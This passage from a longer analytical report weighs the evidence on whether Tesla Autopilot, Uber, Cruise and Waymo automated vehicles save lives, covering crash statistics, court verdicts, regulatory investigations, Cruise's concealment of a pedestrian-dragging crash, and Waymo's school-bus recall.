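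A second death would have doubled the rate to 1.5, well above the national figure, and that death may already have occurred. Consumer Watchdog pointed to a crash that had killed a Tesla driver in China that January. Tesla said at the time that it could not tell whether Autopilot had been on because the car was too badly damaged.

The comparison would have been poor even with far more miles. Tesla's manual says that Autosteer is for highways and limited-access roads, and American interstates have only about half the national death rate per mile. Autopilot's rate looks more than 40 per cent higher than the interstate average, though one death is too few to establish a difference. Cars with Autopilot were also less than two years old, while the average American car was over eleven, and the national figure includes motorcyclists and people in old cars without modern airbags.

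The supervising driver distorts the comparison further. When the driver corrects an Autopilot mistake, the trip still counts as a safe one for Autopilot. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off when the road gets difficult, so the harder miles count as human driving.

Musk's estimate of half a million lives saved is even weaker. It probably came from another figure in Tesla's post, a worldwide average of one death every 60 million miles, which is a little more than twice Autopilot's rate. To reach his estimate, he had to assume that Autopilot would halve deaths on every kind of road in every country. But more than half of the people killed on the world's roads are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and motorcycles cannot use Autosteer.

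The phrase "when used correctly" also makes the comparison unfair, because it excludes people who misuse Autopilot but not human drivers who are drunk, asleep or texting.

### Later evidence on partial automation

Tesla seemed to get official support in January 2017, when NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash without finding a defect and reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. NHTSA had calculated this from Tesla's mileage data, which it kept confidential, so the figure circulated for two years before any outsider could check it. A small consultancy, Quality Control Systems, sued for the data and found in 2019 that the mileage was incomplete for most of the cars. Among cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent, but this result is also unreliable because those cars were a small and unusual group.

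Tesla has since published regular safety reports, in which cars on Autopilot go several times as far between crashes as the average American car. When Noah Goodall, the transport researcher who wrote about risk to cyclists, adjusted some of these figures for road type and driver age, most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

The insurers' institute studied similar systems in Nissans and BMWs and reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that they prevented crashes. Nissans with the system crashed less often, but this was true even on slower roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. David Harkey, the institute's president, called partial automation a convenience, like power windows or heated seats. That year the institute also rated the safeguards in 14 systems, such as checks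 that the driver is paying attention. It rated the safeguards in 11 of them poor, including both of Tesla's.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that automatic emergency braking, combined with a collision warning, prevents about half of the crashes in which a car equipped with it hits the one in front. Carmakers can fit emergency braking without Autosteer, and it doesn't encourage drivers to look away from the road. Tesla often describes Autopilot as one of a set of safety features, but the lives saved by emergency braking don't justify automated steering.

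The evidence does not prove that Autopilot causes more deaths than it prevents. Partial automation may reduce some crashes by keeping tired drivers in their lane and cause others by making alert drivers complacent. The studies so far can't separate the two effects well, and those on Nissans and BMWs provide little evidence about Tesla's more capable software.

### What federal investigators found

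The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, also examined the Williston crash. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers stop drivers from using these systems in conditions they were not designed for, and find better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not reply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) in a later case against the company. Tesla told the court that NHTSA, which can order changes, had ultimately rejected the board's advice.

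NHTSA later reached a similar conclusion, finding that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention", although the system controlled steering and braking enough to make drivers trust it. In many crashes, the driver braked or steered late or not at all. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" added to the problem by suggesting that the driver was not in control. It counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

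In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The update still let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for. NHTSA then opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, noting 20 crashes in cars that had received the update.

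These counts have the opposite fault to Musk's figures, because they give deaths and crashes without the miles driven. Autopilot had covered billions of miles by 2023, and human drivers would have killed dozens of people over that distance. The investigators' findings are good evidence that Tesla could have prevented some deaths, but they don't show whether Autopilot caused more deaths than it prevented.

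Federal regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By July 2026 it had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, one step short of a forced recall, covering 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

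Tesla has also run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025. At first an employee rode in the passenger seat, but since January 2026 some of the cars have carried no employee. Those cars have to be judged on their own record, which is still too short to support any conclusion.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph on such roads, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

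The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off the car's emergency braking. McGee said afterwards that he knew it was his job to watch the road, but that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

Before the crash, McGee had received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" in three months, including one on that trip. A driver who ignores repeated warnings gets a strikeout, which disables the system, but only until the driver puts the car in park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer suspension would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

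In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately.

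Judge Beth Bloom allowed the jury to consider punitive damages because there was evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. A few months earlier, in a case about another death, a Florida appeals court had found no evidence that Tesla knew its system was likely to kill. Bloom said the evidence in her case was much fuller. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict.

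Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

### Tesla's defence

In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver. Tesla has a fair point about causation, since drivers dropped their phones long before Autopilot and others have run the same stop sign without it. Missy Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that she couldn't know whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road in an ordinary car.

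Tesla also argued that no car in the world in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that none had all three features the plaintiffs wanted: limits on where drivers could use the system, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for objects outside the lane. General Motors, though, had been selling a system with the first two since 2017. The third is harder to defend as a requirement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, points out that a car that brakes for things beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

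Tesla then returned to the 2016 argument. It told the court that a feature which makes most people safer will tempt some drivers to take risks, and that holding carmakers liable for those drivers' crashes would "cost lives both now and in the long run". The Chamber agrees that carmakers would abandon useful technology for fear of huge verdicts.

This could happen, and it would do harm if the technology saved lives. But the plaintiffs did not need to argue that Tesla should have withheld Autopilot. One test in Florida law is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. This compares the product with an improved version of itself, as the critic did in the example of ten deaths of which eight were preventable. Confining Autopilot to highways would have led to more deaths only if Autopilot made other roads safer, and Tesla's manual told drivers not to use it on those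 roads. A longer suspension after a strikeout would have affected only people who had just ignored several warnings.

### Who owes the proof

A company can reasonably sell a product before anyone knows whether it will save lives on balance, as happens with most new car features. But Musk went further, saying that delay would be reprehensible and that critics were killing people. Neither claim is true unless Autopilot saves lives on balance.

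The evidence Musk had in 2016 could not support an accusation against either Tesla or its critics. Tesla expected regulators worldwide to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved full self-driving. Average American drivers would cause about 64 deaths over that distance. Autopilot, with one death recorded in 130 million miles, might have caused anywhere from 1 to about 260. A critic who used the upper figure to accuse Tesla of killing nearly 200 more people than average drivers would have been as reckless with the numbers as Musk was.

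The company selling a product should normally have to prove any claim that it saves lives. The company profits if people believe the claim, and it holds the mileage and crash records needed to test it, which outsiders may not be able to get. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla says that earlier in the case she had found no bad faith.

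A company can start selling its system before it has proved that the system saves lives. It can limit the system to the roads where it works best, publish crashes and mileage for each type of road, and drop the claim about lives saved until the figures support it. This answers the best objection to the burden of proof, which is that it could itself cause deaths, because a company can't drive the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock found necessary without releasing the car. Critics who claim that the system kills more people than it saves must prove that too, but they don't need that proof to ask for a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

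### Whether other road users agreed to the trial

Tesla described Autopilot as a beta, or unfinished, version. Under Musk's plan, as quoted by Donnelly, Tesla would keep the label until the system was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle. Meanwhile, customers' cars supplied data Tesla used to improve the software. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case alleged that Tesla delayed fixing known problems to collect more of this data. Tesla denies this.

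McGee had agreed to take part, at least formally. He had to turn Autosteer on in a menu, and each time he used it, the car gave a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel. But he never read the manual, so he may not have understood the risk well. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself.

Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to bear any risk from Autopilot. Tesla can reply that nobody could ask every pedestrian's permission before releasing a new braking system. If Autopilot lowered the risk to bystanders, an ex ante contractualist would say that Benavides and Angulo had no complaint about its release. They could still complain that Tesla had left out cheap safeguards, which would have lowered their risk further while leaving drivers nearly all of Autopilot's benefit.

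Bystanders can't consent individually, so a public authority has to decide for them, but American law gives regulators less control over driver assistance than over robotaxis. California requires a company to obtain permits before it carries passengers in cars with no driver. A carmaker needs no such permit to sell driver assistance, because federal law lets it certify its own cars and NHTSA usually steps in only after they are on the road. Tesla therefore didn't need outside approval for Autopilot before it was used on Card Sound Road.

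## Two crashes that ended programmes, and why machine-caused deaths weigh more

Tesla kept selling Autopilot after the deaths in Williston and Key Largo. Uber and Cruise ran robotaxi programmes with software designed to do all the driving, and neither programme recovered after its one notorious crash. Ordinary driving kills far more people without provoking a comparable response. In 2018, the year of Uber's crash, 36,560 people died on American roads, about 100 a day, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate.

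### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The software could drive an entire mapped route, but it was unfinished, so Uber paid an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency.

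NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software changed its label for her several times, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators said they routinely met people doing so.

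The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and prepared to slow down gently. It still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision altogether. Hard braking a second earlier would not have stopped the car in time, but could have roughly halved the speed of the impact.

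The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer driving the same car could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away.

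Uber relied on the operator's attention and did little to maintain it. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, even though its few checks had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Volvo's own emergency braking also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, so she might well have survived if the car had been an unmodified Volvo with an equally distracted driver.

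The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

Uber stopped testing everywhere the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's braking left on. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep a record of an object's path when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Prosecutors declined in 2019 to charge the company, which sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, the following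 year. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, and the driver fled. About three seconds after the first collision, an empty Cruise robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

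Cruise (2024) commissioned the fullest account, an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and published it with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either. But an alert driver would have noticed hitting something and checked what it was before driving on.

The robotaxi drove on because its software misidentified where it had hit her. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected little of her except a raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, after which Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it kept driving to find a place to stop. It reached 7.7 mph and halted only when one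 wheel turned at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. It appears as "the biggest issue" in notes from one preparatory meeting. Yet the employees who met the regulators did not mention it. They planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. City officials who saw the complete video that afternoon noticed the dragging and asked about it. Journalists saw only a version that stopped before the robotaxi reached the woman. Cruise's executives were preoccupied with correcting early news reports, which had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

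California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found out about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, and within days Cruise had stopped its driverless cars in every city. General Motors (GM), which owned most of Cruise, kept saying for more than a year that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024). On 10 December 2024, it announced that it would stop funding them (GM, 2024). ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM cited the time and money it would need to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market".

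The crash was therefore only one cause of Cruise's closure. Cruise lost its permits and more than a year of business because of it, and Waymo pulled ahead in that time, but no regulator ordered Cruise to close.

### Injury and concealment

California DMV suspended Cruise for both the dragging and the failure to disclose it. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two about the safety of the cars and two about what Cruise told the department or left out. In its order to the company, California DMV (2023) explained that the dragging suggested other Cruise cars might also respond dangerously after hitting a pedestrian, and that the omission had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

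The other official consequences are easier to separate:

| Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|
| Recall of 950 driverless systems | The cars could drive on after hitting a pedestrian |
| $1.5 million federal civil penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to a federal investigation |
| $75,000 that Cruise offered California's utilities commission | Incomplete information about the crash |

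Cruise paid all of this money because of bad reporting. To address the fault itself, it had to keep its cars off the road and repair the software, which is roughly what a regulator focused on saving lives would want. NHTSA also had Cruise review its earlier crash reports, and the company found four that needed more detail.

Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is less clear. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that it did, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Ten months after that report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent "to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A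 Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to hold the charge back for three years if Cruise kept to the terms of the deal.

It makes sense to punish concealment separately and more heavily. A human driver who hits someone by accident may have committed no crime, but driving away is a crime, partly because it stops other people from finding out what happened. A robotaxi company that hides a fault does more damage, because every car with the same software may fail in the same way.

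Cruise would probably have lost much less if it had described the dragging on the first day. By 2 November it had written a software update that would have kept the car still, so a suspension for the fault alone might have lasted weeks or months. But the DMV might still have wanted a long halt, since it had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a robotaxi collided with a fire engine, as InsideEVs reported.

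Uber gave investigators its data after the Tempe crash, and nobody accused it of hiding what happened. Its failing was poor safety practice before the crash. A second operator, regular checks of the video and some form of emergency braking would have cost little compared with the rest of the programme. Uber could have learned just as much from its tests with those safeguards in place, so a supporter of early deployment doesn't have to defend Herzberg's death as necessary for progress.

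### Whether the shutdowns cost lives

CBS News reported that after losing its permits, Cruise said it deployed its cars "in an effort to save lives". If the cars were saving lives, taking them off the road should have led to more deaths.

Halting Uber's tests almost certainly did not directly cause any deaths. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, so its test miles replaced no human driving and only added to the risk on the road. Its record was also poor. By March 2018 its cars had driven roughly three million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have had only about a one in thirty chance of a fatal crash over that distance, and Uber's cars had a human supervisor as well. The earlier crashes had given little warning, since another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of the previous 37 crashes and incidents.

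Cruise's record is harder to interpret. The woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with one of its cars in more than five million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance by the benchmark Waymo uses, so one crash is not evidence that Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous or unusually safe. Cruise had also claimed that its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. That may be true, but a million miles is very little driving. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, a presentation for San Francisco officials dated the day of the suspension, compared claiming success at that stage to getting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon.

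As in the earlier example of 500 robotaxis, a fleet as small as Cruise's would have saved very few lives even if its cars had been perfect. If all 950 had returned to service and covered 47.5 million miles a year, far more than they had been driving, they would have prevented at most about 0.6 deaths a year. The shutdown would therefore have led to less than one additional death in the nearly 14 months before GM's announcement. The effect on injuries could have been larger. At San Francisco's rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had more than 300 such crashes a year over that distance. If Cruise's cars were half as likely to be in one, the shutdown could have led to well over a hundred additional injury crashes.

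The larger possible harm is a delay to self-driving cars in general. In the simplified version of RAND's example, a five-year delay led to about 2,400 more deaths by 2070 for each month of delay. If the Tempe crash set the whole industry back by even one month, the resulting deaths could far outnumber any that Uber's own fleet could have caused or prevented.

But neither shutdown stopped the rest of the industry. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew about 38-fold between Cruise's crash and June 2026. Waymo may have gained some of Cruise's customers, and Cruise's example gave it a strong reason to be open with regulators. It may also have grown more slowly without a strong competitor. Nobody has measured these effects, so it is still speculation to say that the shutdowns led to many extra deaths, or to none.

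### How much safer people want the cars to be

RAND's researchers feared that a public backlash after a crash could do more harm than a cautious start. The best-known evidence about what the public wants comes from *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), which reports three studies of 4,566 people in all. Shariff and his colleagues published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

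In their first study, a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans imagined taking a ride with Uber or Lyft. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average, the threshold for release under RAND's most permissive rule. People were also less willing to ride with a machine than with a human driver when both were 75 or 90 per cent safer than average.

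The participants also estimated what share of accidents would be avoided if everybody drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent, and people who thought they were safer drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer too. The researchers treat this as an example of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average.

This result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. The scale started at zero, so nobody could say they were worse than average. Most drivers can also be safer than average, because a few bad drivers can greatly raise the average number of crashes. If nine drivers in ten have one crash over 20 years and the tenth has 21, the average is three, and those nine could truthfully say that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them.

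The second study fixed both problems by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 per cent, so about half of them placed themselves in the safest quarter, and many must have been wrong. At nearly every level of safety, participants were again less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person.

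In the third study, the researchers tried to correct this overconfidence by telling about half of 1,925 people, recruited online, that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. Those people then rated themselves safer than 61 per cent of drivers on average, compared with 73 per cent among the other participants. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Although overconfidence goes along with high demands on self-driving cars, something else must keep those demands high.

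In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), a study in China, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate both equally.

Four to five times as safe means 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths. Waymo has reduced injury crashes by 82 per cent, so if deaths have fallen as much, it may already have come close to what these people wanted.

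Public fear of self-driving cars can rise sharply after a crash and is slow to fade. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, just after the Tempe crash. In early 2025, when Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers in several cities, the association still found that 61 per cent of drivers were afraid and only 13 per cent would trust the cars. Polls are a poor guide to how people who have never seen a self-driving car will act when offered a ride, and Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that actual behaviour could differ substantially from their results.

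They also studied who would ride in the cars, which is a different question from who would allow them on the road. Someone who refuses to ride in robotaxis mostly affects her own safety. If she votes to ban them, she also affects people who would have ridden in them and pedestrians whom a safer car would not have hit.

### Whether the extra demand is a mistake

Some of the extra demand is a mistake. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Peng Liu and two colleagues described traffic crashes to 1,267 people in a series of experiments. Participants tended to rate a crash as more severe if it involved a self-driving car, even when somebody else had caused it. Arguments about accountability or faulty software can't justify the higher severity rating in those cases, because the self-driving car didn't cause the crash. The first news reports from San Francisco made a similar error by leaving out the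 Nissan.

People also react badly when a product meant to protect them causes harm, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. They accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid a tiny chance of being harmed by the vaccine. Robotaxi companies are especially likely to provoke this reaction because they advertise safety, and Shariff and colleagues suggest that they do so less. That might soften the backlash after a crash, but it would be odd advice for a company that justifies itself to the public mainly by saying it saves lives.

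There are better reasons to demand more of machines. Shariff and colleagues note that people trust an algorithm less when they have less control over it. A driver who switches to a robotaxi gives up control, and if she is safer than average, she may also give up some safety. Yet people also demanded more of a robotaxi than of a human taxi driver, though a passenger controls neither. A passenger could reply that the taxi driver has a reason to be careful because he would be hurt in the same crash. That is a good reason to doubt software with no record, but it doesn't justify choosing the more dangerous driver once both records are known.

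Lack of consent is a stronger complaint for people outside the car. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a software test. San Francisco had asked the state to set safety requirements before robotaxis expanded there, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but the state let them expand anyway. Residents can reasonably object to having no say, which is a reason to give the city a vote but doesn't show how safe the cars should be.

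Human drivers and machines also differ in accountability. After the Tempe crash, a court convicted the operator but none of the people who had decided that one operator was enough. If a car has no operator, that person isn't there to prosecute either. Koopman argues that the law should hold a computer driver accountable as it does a human one, with the manufacturer owing the duty of care. If legislators did this, people would have less reason to demand extra safety to make up for weak accountability. Until then, the demand is reasonable, although pedestrians are still better off with a very safe car that nobody answers for than with a dangerous driver who goes to prison.

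The best reason to give a machine-caused death more weight is that every car in the fleet may have the same fault. A death caused by a human driver is almost no evidence of how other drivers will behave, whereas Cruise's crash showed that hundreds of cars could make the same mistake. Regulators therefore had good reason to react more strongly to it than to the Nissan driver's crime, even though that driver behaved far worse.

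How much one death should change an estimate of the cars' safety depends on how far the fleet has driven. Suppose that before Uber's tests an official thought the cars equally likely to be ten times as safe as human drivers or ten times as dangerous. Over three million miles, the safe fleet would cause 0.0033 deaths on average and the dangerous one 0.33. A single death is about 70 times as likely if the cars are dangerous, so the official should be almost sure that they are. If nobody had died, the official would have learned little, because even a dangerous fleet would have had a 72 per cent chance of causing no deaths.

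Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the dangerous fleet would cause about 30 deaths and the safe one 0.3. If Waymo's cars had caused only one death over that distance, that would be strong evidence that they were safe. So people were right to take one death very seriously in 2018, but one death caused by a Waymo would not prove that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

Koopman recommended in 2023 that cities expect no robotaxi deaths for several years. A death would have been a reasonable warning sign in the small fleets of 2023, because even cars no safer than human drivers would rarely have killed anyone over so few miles. But if a city still treated any death as grounds for a shutdown when its fleet drove 200 million miles a year, it would eventually shut down cars ten times as safe as human drivers.

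A fatal crash can still justify pausing a very safe fleet if it reveals a fault that will probably kill again before the company can repair it. Cruise had a remedy for its whole fleet within a month, but no comparable update can stop human drivers from looking at their phones. Being able to repair a whole fleet this quickly is a good reason to halt it briefly and fix the fault, but a much weaker reason to end a programme.

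## The school-bus recall: a known fault in a fleet with a good average

Waymo had a much better record than Cruise when its cars began driving past stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025. Every American state forbids passing a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo found a cause and sent out a repair, but the violations continued. The company refused a school district's demand to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. A year later, federal regulators were still investigating whether the repair had worked.

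### How the cars came to pass school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the extended stop arm, a sign that swings out to halt traffic. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the federal investigation on 17 October, cites a media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other Waymos had probably done the same.

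Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

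Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

### The demand to stop in school hours

By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded far more violations than the number of citations Waymo had received. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that it had updated its software, though some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Once, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had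 crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had stopped driving during those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Atlanta's schools also asked for a pause during school hours, according to Education Week (2026).

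Waymo kept driving. School Bus Fleet reports that an assistant chief of the district's police said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". The district could not force Waymo to stop, because a 2017 Texas law bars local authorities from regulating self-driving cars.

On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board, an internal committee, reviewed the fault along with figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to issue a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought its recent updates were enough. The recall covered 3,067 cars but took none off the road, because all of them already had the new software. Waymo began its statement, quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), by saying it was "incredibly proud" of its safety record.

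### Whether the repair worked

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction and stopped for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth human driver passed the bus before an employee in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account. It is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

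This violation could have happened even if the software correction worked perfectly. Waymo had stopped its cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way, but this car drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer. A company can therefore fix the cause named in a recall without eliminating the behaviour that worries people.

Austin's schools helped Waymo test its cars with seven buses, but violations continued afterward and the district's count rose to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

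On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

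Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. Cars had been driving with the fault for only about two months before the correction, and the period after it was much longer, so the weekly rate could have fallen even if most incidents came afterwards. Austin's count suggests that it did fall, since 14 of the city's 24 violations came before Waymo's assurance of 5 November. NHTSA has presumably counted many incidents that Austin did not. The correction did not end the violations, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can say how much it reduced them.

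### Whether people are worse

Streetsblog USA (2026) points out that the insurers' study that confirmed Waymo's low crash rate looked only at collisions, not at passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. A car that passes a school bus without a collision therefore does not affect that rate.

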